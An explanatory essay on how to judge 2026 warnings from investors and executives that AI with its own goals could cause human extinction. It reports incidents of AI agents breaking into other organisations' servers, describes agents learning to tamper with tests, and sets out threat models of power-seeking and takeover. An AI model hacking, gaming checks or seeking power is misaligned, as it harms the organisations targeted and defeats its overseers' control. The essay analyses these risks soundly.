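# Warnings from investors and executives outside the AI labs that AI with its own goals could cause human extinction: how to judge the argument

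## The warnings of 2026 and the ideas they assume

In 2026 several investors and executives who do not run AI companies warned publicly that an AI system with its own goals could cause human extinction. Among them were Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) traces this fear to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to end up in charge of people. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and people would be unable to stop them. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction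 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument and its vocabulary come from AI researchers, who use ordinary words such as "goal" and "control" in narrower senses than usual.

### The vocabulary

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. A bank that uses Anthropic's model Claude for its customer letters is not a lab, even if it depends heavily on AI.

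An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. If someone asks a chatbot when the last train to Leeds leaves, it gives one answer. An agent told to get someone to Leeds by nine will search the timetables, buy a ticket and rebook if the train is cancelled. The warnings mostly concern agents, because their mistakes take effect at once, without a person having to act on an answer first.

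A goal, for an AI system, is an outcome that the system steers towards across varied situations. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, though nobody thinks it enjoys winning. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, uses the word in this limited sense when he says of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not assume that the machine has feelings or awareness, so replying that a computer cannot really want anything does not refute it.

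Labs train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning, rather than by writing goals into them line by line. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the score depends on whether a piece of software passes its tests, the agent may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which scores just as well. In the second case, it has learned an unintended goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. For example, an aligned agent asked to cut a supermarket's electricity bill would find a cheaper tariff rather than switch off the freezers at night.

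Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in biology, law, engineering, persuasion and military planning at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), makes one of the strongest versions of the claim, that we should expect human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like present methods.

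Many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. A model might find a training trick that makes its successor a slightly better researcher, and the successor then finds the next trick sooner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that once AI does all of the research, each advance raises both the number and the quality of the automated researchers working on the next one. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power would slow this process, and Christiano calls the evidence on which effect is stronger "very uncertain". If the self-improvement effect is stronger, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the near-decade since the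 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Veiga gives the example of hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, who used Anthropic's AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. People chose the targets in that attack, but nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026. Warnings about AI with its own goals concern events like the Hugging Face break-in. A terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help would be a case of misuse, so it would not be evidence for those warnings.

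Speakers most often blur the last distinction, between mass death, loss of control and extinction. Mass death means that very many people die but others survive, as in a pandemic that killed a third of humanity. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. It could happen without any deaths, for instance if AI systems ran the banks, power grids and armies and nobody could switch them off or overrule them. Extinction is the death of all humans. Christiano writes that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, "most people could die", which is mass death. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, speaks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". A 15% chance of losing control amounts to a 15% chance of extinction only if every loss of control leads to extinction.

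### Who counts as an outside speaker

An outside speaker is an executive or investor who does not run or work for a lab. Jensen is one, but Amodei is not, and neither is Christiano, who sits on a board that oversees OpenAI.

Investors who work outside the labs can still own part of them, which makes the line between insiders and outsiders less clear. Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and also put money into Anthropic, according to Fortune (2023), which called him an AI bull. Such an investor may hear more from the labs than the public does, and also has a financial stake in what the public believes about them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, so almost any fund manager who talks about AI may now own part of a lab.

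### July to December 2026

The sequence began with accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain guardrails before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the products customers use.

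Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his central claim, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is testimony about what Coxon's colleagues believe, and it could be accurate even if they are wrong. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Some critics accuse the labs of talking up danger to raise their valuations. That charge fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

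Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He didn't explain how he reached that number, and his wording doesn't distinguish misuse from AI acting on its own goals. Axios and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* credit the figure to Hubinger, but Veiga's overview for the Associated Press, published five days later, attributes a 10% estimate to Coxon. Coxon may have given a similar number, or the two men may have been mixed up.

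Christiano published his statement on 9 September. It rests on the claims that automated research could soon speed up AI progress very sharply, and that training agents to collect as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said these were subjective beliefs and that he had no model that would yield stable figures.

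The first warning from a financier in this series came on Friday 11 September, when Jensen spoke on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots. Gestión covered the appearance in *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026).

The next day, Amodei called for slowing AI development, though not halting it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had shown a degree of misalignment that would be catastrophic in a more capable group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a much smaller disaster than the one Hubinger warned of, though Amodei expected the scale to grow from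 there. He proposed independent evaluators inside each lab, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also observed that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that Altman told Fortune OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

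More financiers spoke up that month. Jones, who had written about AI for Time in *Why AI Rings Every One of My Alarm Bells* (2025), returned to the subject. According to IBTimes UK's *Big Short's Michael Burry Hopes Markets Crash to Stop 'Skynet IPO'* (2026), the investor Michael Burry was hoping by the end of September for a market crash that would stop the labs' share sales. Jensen spoke three days after the most widely read warning ever to come out of a lab, and Burry three weeks after it. Having heard Coxon and Hubinger may partly explain why they agree with them, though Jones at least was worried a year earlier.

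More estimates appeared in November. Christiano gave a public lecture in Toronto on the 10th, which Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes at length. On the 16th he appeared on a podcast whose host summarised his views in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Another figure appeared a day later in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The numbers look inconsistent because they are probabilities of different things.

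| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Christiano, September | 4%, 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year, three years | Christiano |
| Christiano, November | about 10% | AI takeover | next year | Constantin |
| Christiano, November | maybe 20% | misaligned AI leaves a person dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | within a year | Wilkins |
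| Christiano, November | roughly a coin flip | AI takeover | if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | Wilkins |
| Christiano, November | 1 in 3 | a superintelligence exists that could overthrow the government | within a year, with no slowing down | Patel |

Only Hubinger's row is about extinction. The last row covers what AI could do, not whether it would do it. Conditions also get lost easily. Wilkins presents the coin flip as perhaps the best odds available, but Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path. One real change is that Christiano's figure for disaster within a year rose from 4% for loss of control to about 10% for takeover, a closely related event, in a little over two months.

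Also in November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Tallinn's remarks came last, in December.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

As Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, AI models now write most of the code at the big AI companies, but four years earlier they could hardly write a coherent line. By November he was describing AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain". Agents can break into the systems of real organisations, as they did in the summer. AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI, though people still take part. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate that research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks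 this could take from several months to several years. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at the level needed. It came out months before the July incidents and the acceleration that Amodei describes, so its finding is less reassuring now.

### Steps for judging a warning

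A reader faced with a warning like Jensen's can work through it in this order:

1. Establish the claim. Find the speaker's own words, and note which outcome they describe, by what date and on what condition.
2. Write the argument out as premises. There are five: AI becomes capable enough; it has unintended goals; these lead it to act against people; people fail to stop it; everyone dies.
3. Test each premise separately against theory, experiments, real incidents and the best critics. Strong evidence for the second does nothing for the fifth.
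4. Weigh the speaker, asking what they are in a position to know and what they stand to gain or lose if others believe them.
5. Estimate a probability, keeping extinction apart from loss of control and mass death.
6. Decide what follows for policy or for one's own money. A probability alone does not settle this, because a 2% chance of extinction might justify costly precautions and a 20% chance would still leave open which ones work.

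## Establishing what each executive or investor claimed

News of a warning often arrives third-hand. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), for example, summarizes a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, which summarized a BBC interview. At each stage, a writer can drop an "if" or change a "could" to a "will". So it is worth checking the recording, or a text the speaker signed, before judging whether the speaker is right.

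### What to write down

Five details settle what a warning amounts to: its cause, its severity, its probability, its time span and any condition attached.

An executive or investor who calls AI "dangerous" may be worried about AI pursuing its own goals, people misusing AI, or social breakdown such as mass unemployment or a financial crash. In an earlier note to clients, Jensen wrote that the AI boom had entered "a more dangerous chapter". He meant that the big technology companies were racing to spend money on AI, and that a fall in their share prices would not stop them. Someone searching for his views on human survival could easily cite that phrase by mistake.

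The harms people warn of range from economic damage through mass death to extinction. Many published estimates are for "p(doom)", the probability of doom. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people use this to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "20%" may therefore disagree about how likely extinction is.

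An executive or investor who says AI "could" cause extinction may have any probability above zero in mind. If a report gives a number, it helps to check who gave it and for what event. The time span matters because "in our lifetimes" leaves decades to prepare and "in the next few years" does not.

The conditions attached to a claim are the easiest part to leave out when reporting it. A doctor who tells a patient that drinking will kill him unless he stops is predicting his death only if he keeps drinking. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. The investor's probability of extinction by that route is then 5%, and a reporter who leaves out the "if" and reports 50% has overstated it tenfold.

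### Jensen's "if"

McIntyre (2026), in *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*, quotes the central sentence of Greg Jensen's Odd Lots interview of 11 September. Jensen said that if you believe people can create "an intelligence that's smarter than us, that'll pursue its own goals", then "the rest follows logically".

In Jensen's view, anyone who accepts that people can build an AI smarter than themselves, and that it will have goals of its own, should also accept the conclusion. This claim is conditional, so a person could agree with it and still think nobody will ever build such a machine. "The rest" has to include why the AI would act against people, why they would fail to stop it, and why everyone would then die. McIntyre also reports Jensen saying that if a deadly process did begin, the people who created it might be able to stop it, which fits poorly with "follows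 logically".

Jensen did forecast a lesser harm in the same interview. The fullest account is in Chinese, in Eastmoney's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), roughly "Bridgewater executive: people may only rein in AI after it has cost lives". In Eastmoney's translation, Jensen says history suggests that nobody will act until AI starts killing people, and that this is bound to happen. He compared the moment to February 2020. Deaths caused by AI could fall far short of extinction, so a reader can find the forecast convincing without accepting the conditional, or the other way round.

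Jensen's examples make it clear enough that the cause he had in mind was AI with its own goals. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an early sign of how AI might get out of control, and he told a story about a frustrated AI that decides to kill the people training it. He expected 14% of jobs to change fundamentally within three years, but neither Eastmoney nor McIntyre reports him giving a probability or a date for extinction.

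A few lines below Jensen's words, McIntyre's piece gives a figure of more than 10%. The figure comes from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose view McIntyre says Jensen's comments "echo". Someone skimming the page could easily think that the head of Bridgewater puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, but the figure isn't Jensen's and he doesn't head Bridgewater. McIntyre calls him the fund's "chief" in the headline and describes him as "running" the fund in the line below. Jensen's page on Bridgewater's site, *Greg Jensen*, gives his title as Managing Chief Investment Officer, though some entries there from the same summer still list him as co-CIO. The chief executive is Nir Bar Dea. Eastmoney and Gestión, a Peruvian business newspaper, both described Jensen's job correctly.

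The severity also varies between outlets. McIntyre writes that Jensen told Bloomberg AI could wipe out humanity. Gestión's page title describes AI killing people before anyone can control it, which matches the forecast but omits the conditional. Bridgewater's one-line summary of the interview mentions only "AI-caused disasters". All three are defensible descriptions of the same conversation. Anyone relying on Jensen's exact position should listen to the podcast.

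### Tallinn's two conditions

Jaan Tallinn's warning is closer to a forecast, and its date is nearer. On Saturday 5 December 2026, the BBC reported his interview with its programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He said no government has realised "what is actually going to happen in the next few years", then added "unless they do something about it". The quotation comes from The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), which carried a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The quoted sentence does not include the word "extinction", but Jowhar's *Anthropic Investor Warns Human Extinction Could Happen Within Years* (2026) puts "human extinction" in quotation marks in its opening line, so he probably used the phrase elsewhere in the interview.

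Tallinn attributed the danger to recursive self-improvement, which he warned could outpace human oversight. He wants governments to temporarily halt the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. His concern is AI that nobody controls, rather than misuse, though the published quotations don't mention what goals such an AI would have.

Reports differ on the condition Tallinn attached to his warning. The Express Tribune and The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction [sic] due to AI* (2026) say extinction is possible unless governments act, while Daily Baltic says humanity could face extinction if AI slips beyond human control. The two conditions give different results if governments do nothing but people keep control anyway, because the labs solve alignment or progress stalls. The Express Tribune's wording covers that future, since governments have failed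 to act, but Daily Baltic's doesn't. A reader who thinks governments will do little but control will probably hold should therefore find The Express Tribune's version much more alarming.

Two smaller changes make the warning stronger. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, writes that Tallinn "expects" extinction if AI escapes control, while most of the other outlets wrote "could". Expecting something normally means thinking it more likely than not. The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) puts extinction "in the next five years" in the line under its headline, but Tallinn's quoted words are "the next few years". Five is a reasonable guess at what he meant by "few", but he never gave that number, and a reader in 2032 might use it to claim he was wrong.

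### Jones and the fifty million

Paul Tudor Jones has warned about AI several times, and he has not always meant the same danger. In May 2025 he told CNBC that AI posed an imminent threat to humanity "in our lifetimes". He had just come from a small technology conference where he said a panel included leading modellers from the big AI companies. He said one panellist thought the world would take the danger seriously only after an accident that killed 50 to 100 million people. Jones also described a proposition put to attendees that AI had a 10% chance of killing half of humanity within 20 years.

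The most extreme number in Jones's account is half of humanity, or about four billion people. That would be mass death, not extinction, and the number was a proposition for debate rather than his own estimate. The 50 to 100 million deaths in the panellist's remark would be about 1% of the world's population. The panellist also described those deaths as what finally gets people to act, which implies that some people would survive and be able to act.

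Jones told the story again on a podcast in 2026. Podcast Digest's *Legendary Trader Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Bubbles and Buffett* summarises the episode, but it was apparently written by a machine, so its quotations may not be exact. It presents the remark about 50 or 100 million deaths as the "consensus answer" of four modellers, one from each of the largest labs. This is firmer than the earlier version, and the change came either from Jones's memory or from the summary. Both versions are second-hand testimony about what people at the labs said in a closed room, and Jones named none of them. On the podcast he called for compulsory watermarks on AI-made content, which would help against forgery, a form of misuse, but not against an agent with goals of its own.

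Jones's essay in Time appeared between those two interviews. *I've spent my life measuring risk*, a digest of the essay published by the Indian investment firm Marcellus, reports that Jones opened with unemployment among recent graduates, then at 5.8%, and Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. So Jones has warned at different times about mass death, forgery and lost jobs.

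Jones's latest warning appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 10 September 2026, a day before Jensen's interview. According to Eastmoney's roundup of that week's remarks, he called the arrival of the AI era ominous and compared it to waiting for a category 6 hurricane. The official hurricane scale stops at 5, so he evidently expects something worse than anything on record. But the comparison includes no cause or number of deaths, and nobody can check it against later events. It belongs in the record only as evidence of how worried Jones is.

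### Warnings about other dangers

Nir Bar Dea has mostly spoken about AI together with Jensen. They published a guest essay in the New York Times on 14 August 2026 and another in The Economist on 26 October. They also recorded conversations for clients in August. Bridgewater says that one is about "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents", and that another is about the risks around a major safety incident and the loss of jobs to AI. In September the firm published *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, which it lists among its work on AI regulation.

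An accident is by definition not misuse, so an AI with unintended goals might well cause the accidents that Bar Dea has in mind. However, none of the firm's summaries mention extinction. Jensen had already argued in a July call, *A Critical Time for AI* (Jensen, 2026), that growing capability brings safety risks that justify regulation, and his chief executive shares that position. Jensen seems to speak only for himself about possible human extinction.

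In a video for the World Economic Forum, Bridgewater founder Ray Dalio warned about a financial bubble and inequality, not human extinction. He expects AI to raise productivity enormously, and he also expects a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" and very large differences in wealth. He says the real question "isn't so much about AI as it is human nature". Pringle (2026), *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, makes him sound as if he endorsed a prediction of extinction. It opens by noting that some AI leaders foresee a jobs boom and others "the end of humanity", and then reports that Dalio thinks both optimists and pessimists are correct.

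Bill Gates published a signed essay of about 6,000 words on his website on 26 August 2026. Two days later, Forrest and Caravello went through it in *Bill Gates on the “Turbulent AI Era”*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Gates predicts "one of the most turbulent times in human history". Most of what Forrest and Caravello describe concerns jobs. Gates thinks entry-level and mid-level office work is most at risk, followed by physical work as robots improve, which he expects by the end of the decade. On security, he worries about two kinds of misuse: that people with little skill can now mount cyberattacks, and that AI will make it much easier for someone to design a deadly new disease.

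One part of Gates's case is relevant to AI with its own goals. He believes AI may be hard to steer reliably, and he connects this to how labs train it. He would support a credible plan to slow AI development worldwide. But in Forrest and Caravello's account, he doesn't claim that the steering problem could cause human extinction, and his more extreme language is about inequality, where he says AI may turn out to be "the worst source of injustice".

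Of the six, only Jensen and Tallinn made reported statements that amount to a warning of extinction by AI acting on its own, and both attached a condition. None of the six gave a probability of extinction in these reports.

| Speaker and setting | Cause | Severity | Time span | Condition | Extinction by AI with its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen, Odd Lots, 11 September 2026 | AI smarter than people, with its own goals | humanity wiped out | none | if people can build such an AI | yes, as a conditional |
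| Jensen, same interview | AI out of control | some people killed | none | none | no |
| Tallinn, BBC, December 2026 | AI that improves itself beyond human oversight | extinction | next few years | unless governments act, or if control fails | yes, though he is not quoted on its goals |
| Jones, CNBC, May 2025 | left open | threat to humanity; half of humanity in the proposition he described | "in our lifetimes"; 20 years in the proposition | none | unclear |
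| Jones, podcast, 2026 | an unspecified accident | 50 to 100 million deaths | none | none | no |
| Jones, Wall Street Journal, 10 September 2026 | the AI era in general | a "category 6 hurricane" | none | none | no |
| Bar Dea, essays and client talks, August to October 2026 | safety accidents, job losses | catastrophe of unstated size | none | without regulation | no |
| Dalio, World Economic Forum video, September 2026 | bubble, inequality | economic | none | none | no |
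| Gates, essay, 26 August 2026 | job losses, misuse, AI that is hard to steer | turbulence, injustice, possible new diseases | end of the decade for physical jobs | unless society prepares | no |

### Business warnings before 2026

Tallinn came to this view long before the summer's incidents. In 2009 he read the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and soon began funding research on the dangers of advanced AI. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a US campaigning organisation. He has also given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to AI safety groups, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. His BBC interview is therefore weak evidence that the events of 2026 are persuading people who had doubts. Gates is better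 evidence, since he had spent years talking mainly about what AI could do for health and education.

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times in April 2023. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He feared it might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The cause he feared is clearly autonomous AI, but "obsolescence or destruction" covers more than extinction, since people could become obsolete and still be alive. He gave no probability and thought it very hard to predict when God-like AI would arrive. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute.

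The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Business people outside the labs who signed it included Gates, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who then ran the software company Asana. The statement names extinction explicitly, but it covers misuse as well as AI with its own goals, and a signatory could believe the risk to be 1% or 50%. Gates's signature shows that he took extinction seriously enough in 2023 to sign. That doesn't make his 2026 essay, which is about other things, a warning of extinction.

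Warren Buffett's famous comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is often mistaken for a warning about AI with its own goals. At Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting in May 2024, he said that mankind had let the genie out of the bottle with nuclear weapons, and that AI was already part of the way out. He had been alarmed by a fake video of himself, convincing enough that he thought it might have fooled him into sending money. He expected fraud to become a great growth industry. The danger he described was people misusing AI to steal others' savings. According to Podcast Digest, Buffett also sent Jones a note after a CNBC appearance, agreeing with him "100%" but adding that the genie was already out. Since Jones tends to raise several dangers at once, it is hard to tell which of them Buffett was agreeing about.

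In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories from business included Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin. The statement proposes a policy, and its short preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and, last, possible extinction. Someone worried only about jobs could sign it in good conscience, so Branson's signature alone doesn't show that he predicts human extinction.

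### The Yale survey

Individual speakers are a poor guide to what business leaders in general believe, because reporters seek out the alarming ones. Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, run by the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, conducted the best-known poll of a larger group. It surveyed 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at an online event in June 2023. CNN's headline was that 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

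The 42% combines the 8% who said AI could destroy humanity within five years and the 34% who said ten, about 50 people in total. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". None of the options CNN reported fit the view that AI might destroy humanity in 30 years.

An executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly have joined the 42%, because the question again asked only what AI "could" do. It also didn't separate AI with its own goals from misuse. Another question in the same poll suggests that the respondents made distinctions not reflected in the headline. Asked whether people were overstating the potential for an AI catastrophe, 58% said no. If all 119 answered both questions, at least 16% must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential for catastrophe wasn't overstated. Those answers are consistent, because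 a catastrophe can leave most people alive.

The sample included only people who came to Sonnenfeld's event and chose to answer, so the percentages can't be generalized to all chief executives. They are also more than three years old, from a time when AI mostly answered questions and agents could do little by themselves. The big annual surveys of chief executives, such as PwC's, cover revenue, staffing and cyber risk but don't include extinction as an answer option.

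## Writing the argument out as premises

Greg Jensen's sentence has two premises: people can create an intelligence smarter than themselves, and it will pursue its own goals. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are. We can test Jensen's by looking for a case, however far-fetched, in which both premises are true and humanity survives.

Such cases are easy to find. People might be able to build the AI but decide not to. They might build it, and its training might give it the harmless goal of proving theorems on the computers it already has. It might plan to take the world's farmland for data centres, but its operators might notice and switch it off. Or it might take over most of the planet but leave a few million people alive.

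Corporations are a real-life case. An oil company can do things that no individual can, and it pursues profit whether or not any one employee cares about it, yet humanity has survived. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, lists corporations among the objections to an argument much like Jensen's. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, which would not be true of a corporation made up entirely of AIs. That is a good reply, but it adds a premise, missing from Jensen's sentence, about what the AIs' values would be.

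Listeners can't check the premises Jensen left unstated. He may well believe them, and he was speaking on a podcast, where nobody lists every step.

### The five premises

Closing each of those gaps gives the full argument:

1. Someone builds and runs an AI capable enough to have a real chance of overpowering humanity. It could be one system or a great many copies working together. This premise is false if progress stalls below that level, or if governments and companies hold back from building such an AI.
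2. That AI has goals its makers did not intend. This is false if training reliably produces the goals the makers had in mind, or if the most capable systems have no lasting goals and just do the task in front of them.
3. Those goals lead the AI to act against people, by taking things they need to live or by removing their power to interfere. It doesn't have to hate anyone. The premise is false if the unintended goals are harmless or easily satisfied, or if the AI also cares enough about people to hold back.
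4. People fail to stop it. This is false if they notice in time and can shut it down, or if their defences hold, including any other AI systems on their side.
5. Everyone dies. This is false if anyone survives, whether in hiding or under the AI's rule.

The argument is now valid, since if all five premises are true, an AI with unintended goals has caused human extinction. But validity was easy to achieve, because the premises describe a sequence of events that ends with the conclusion itself. Listing them therefore gives nobody a reason to believe them, but it does show where people disagree. Someone who asks "why would it want to hurt us?" doubts premise 3, and someone who says "just unplug it" doubts premise 4.

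All five premises have to be true of the same AI. A highly capable AI with the right goals and a weak one with the wrong goals don't together pose a threat. Each premise also has to be judged assuming the earlier ones are true. Premise 4, for example, is about an AI that is already acting against people and might be able to overpower them, so the fact that people can switch off today's chatbots doesn't refute it.

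### Careful versions of the argument

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith's six premises, all about the period up to 2070, are:

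1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
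6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The premise about incentives strengthens the weak "can" in Jensen's sentence by giving a reason to expect that people will build what they can build. The premise about difficulty is a comparison, so it can be true even if many systems are safe, as long as some dangerous ones also look good enough to release. Carlsmith also puts less weight than many writers on recursive self-improvement and on a single AI coming to dominate the world. Jaan Tallinn's warning rests on self-improvement, so an objection to that warning may not refute Carlsmith's argument.

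The conclusion of Carlsmith's argument, though, is catastrophe, and no step says that everyone dies. Anyone who cites Carlsmith to support a prediction of extinction needs to add premise 5 and defend it separately.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), disputes premise 3. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal, but nobody would die as a result. Agents also don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Thorstad writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI would cause disaster only if it wanted something badly enough to disempower humanity for it, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish that one would. His objection doesn't affect premise 2,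 but it means premise 3 has to be about strong and dangerous goals, not merely imperfect ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) organise the argument around four questions: why AI might seek power, why it might succeed, why that could be catastrophic, and why people would build and deploy such systems. Their account of why AI might succeed is broader than Jensen's "smarter than us". Because software is easy to copy, AI systems might succeed through sheer numbers, and people might also hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof, which is a much more modest standard than "follows logically".

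Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the boldest version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, like Jensen's sentence, and the book limits it to superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The first part argues that labs grow AI systems rather than designing them in detail, so training gives them preferences nobody chose. It also argues that hardly any of those preferences would be best satisfied by a world with people in it, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. The second part is a fictional story of how one AI might win, and the third argues for stopping development.

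Bensinger and colleagues make a similar argument in the institute's shorter essay, and also explain why these writers barely treat premise 5 as a separate step. They think most states of the world that a superintelligence might try to bring about are incompatible with human life, so an AI that succeeded would usually leave no survivors.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Bales and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
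|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable enough | possible, affordable, with strong incentives | very capable, very numerous, or given power by people | assumed: "if anyone builds it" |
| 2. Unintended goals | safe systems much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | training can reward or teach the wrong thing | present methods produce preferences nobody chose |
| 3. Acts against people | some deployed systems seek power | AI competes with people for resources and influence | almost any such preferences are better served without people |
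| 4. People fail to stop it | nearly all of humanity loses power | makers may see the danger too late | people would lose |
| 5. Everyone dies | not part of the argument | one possible catastrophe among several | follows from what the AI wants |

The word "anyone" makes the book's claim much harder to defend than Carlsmith's. A single superintelligence built with today's methods that left people alive would disprove the book's claim but not Carlsmith's, which requires only that some systems go wrong. Finding Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident is therefore not enough to reject Carlsmith's argument.

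### The comparison with species

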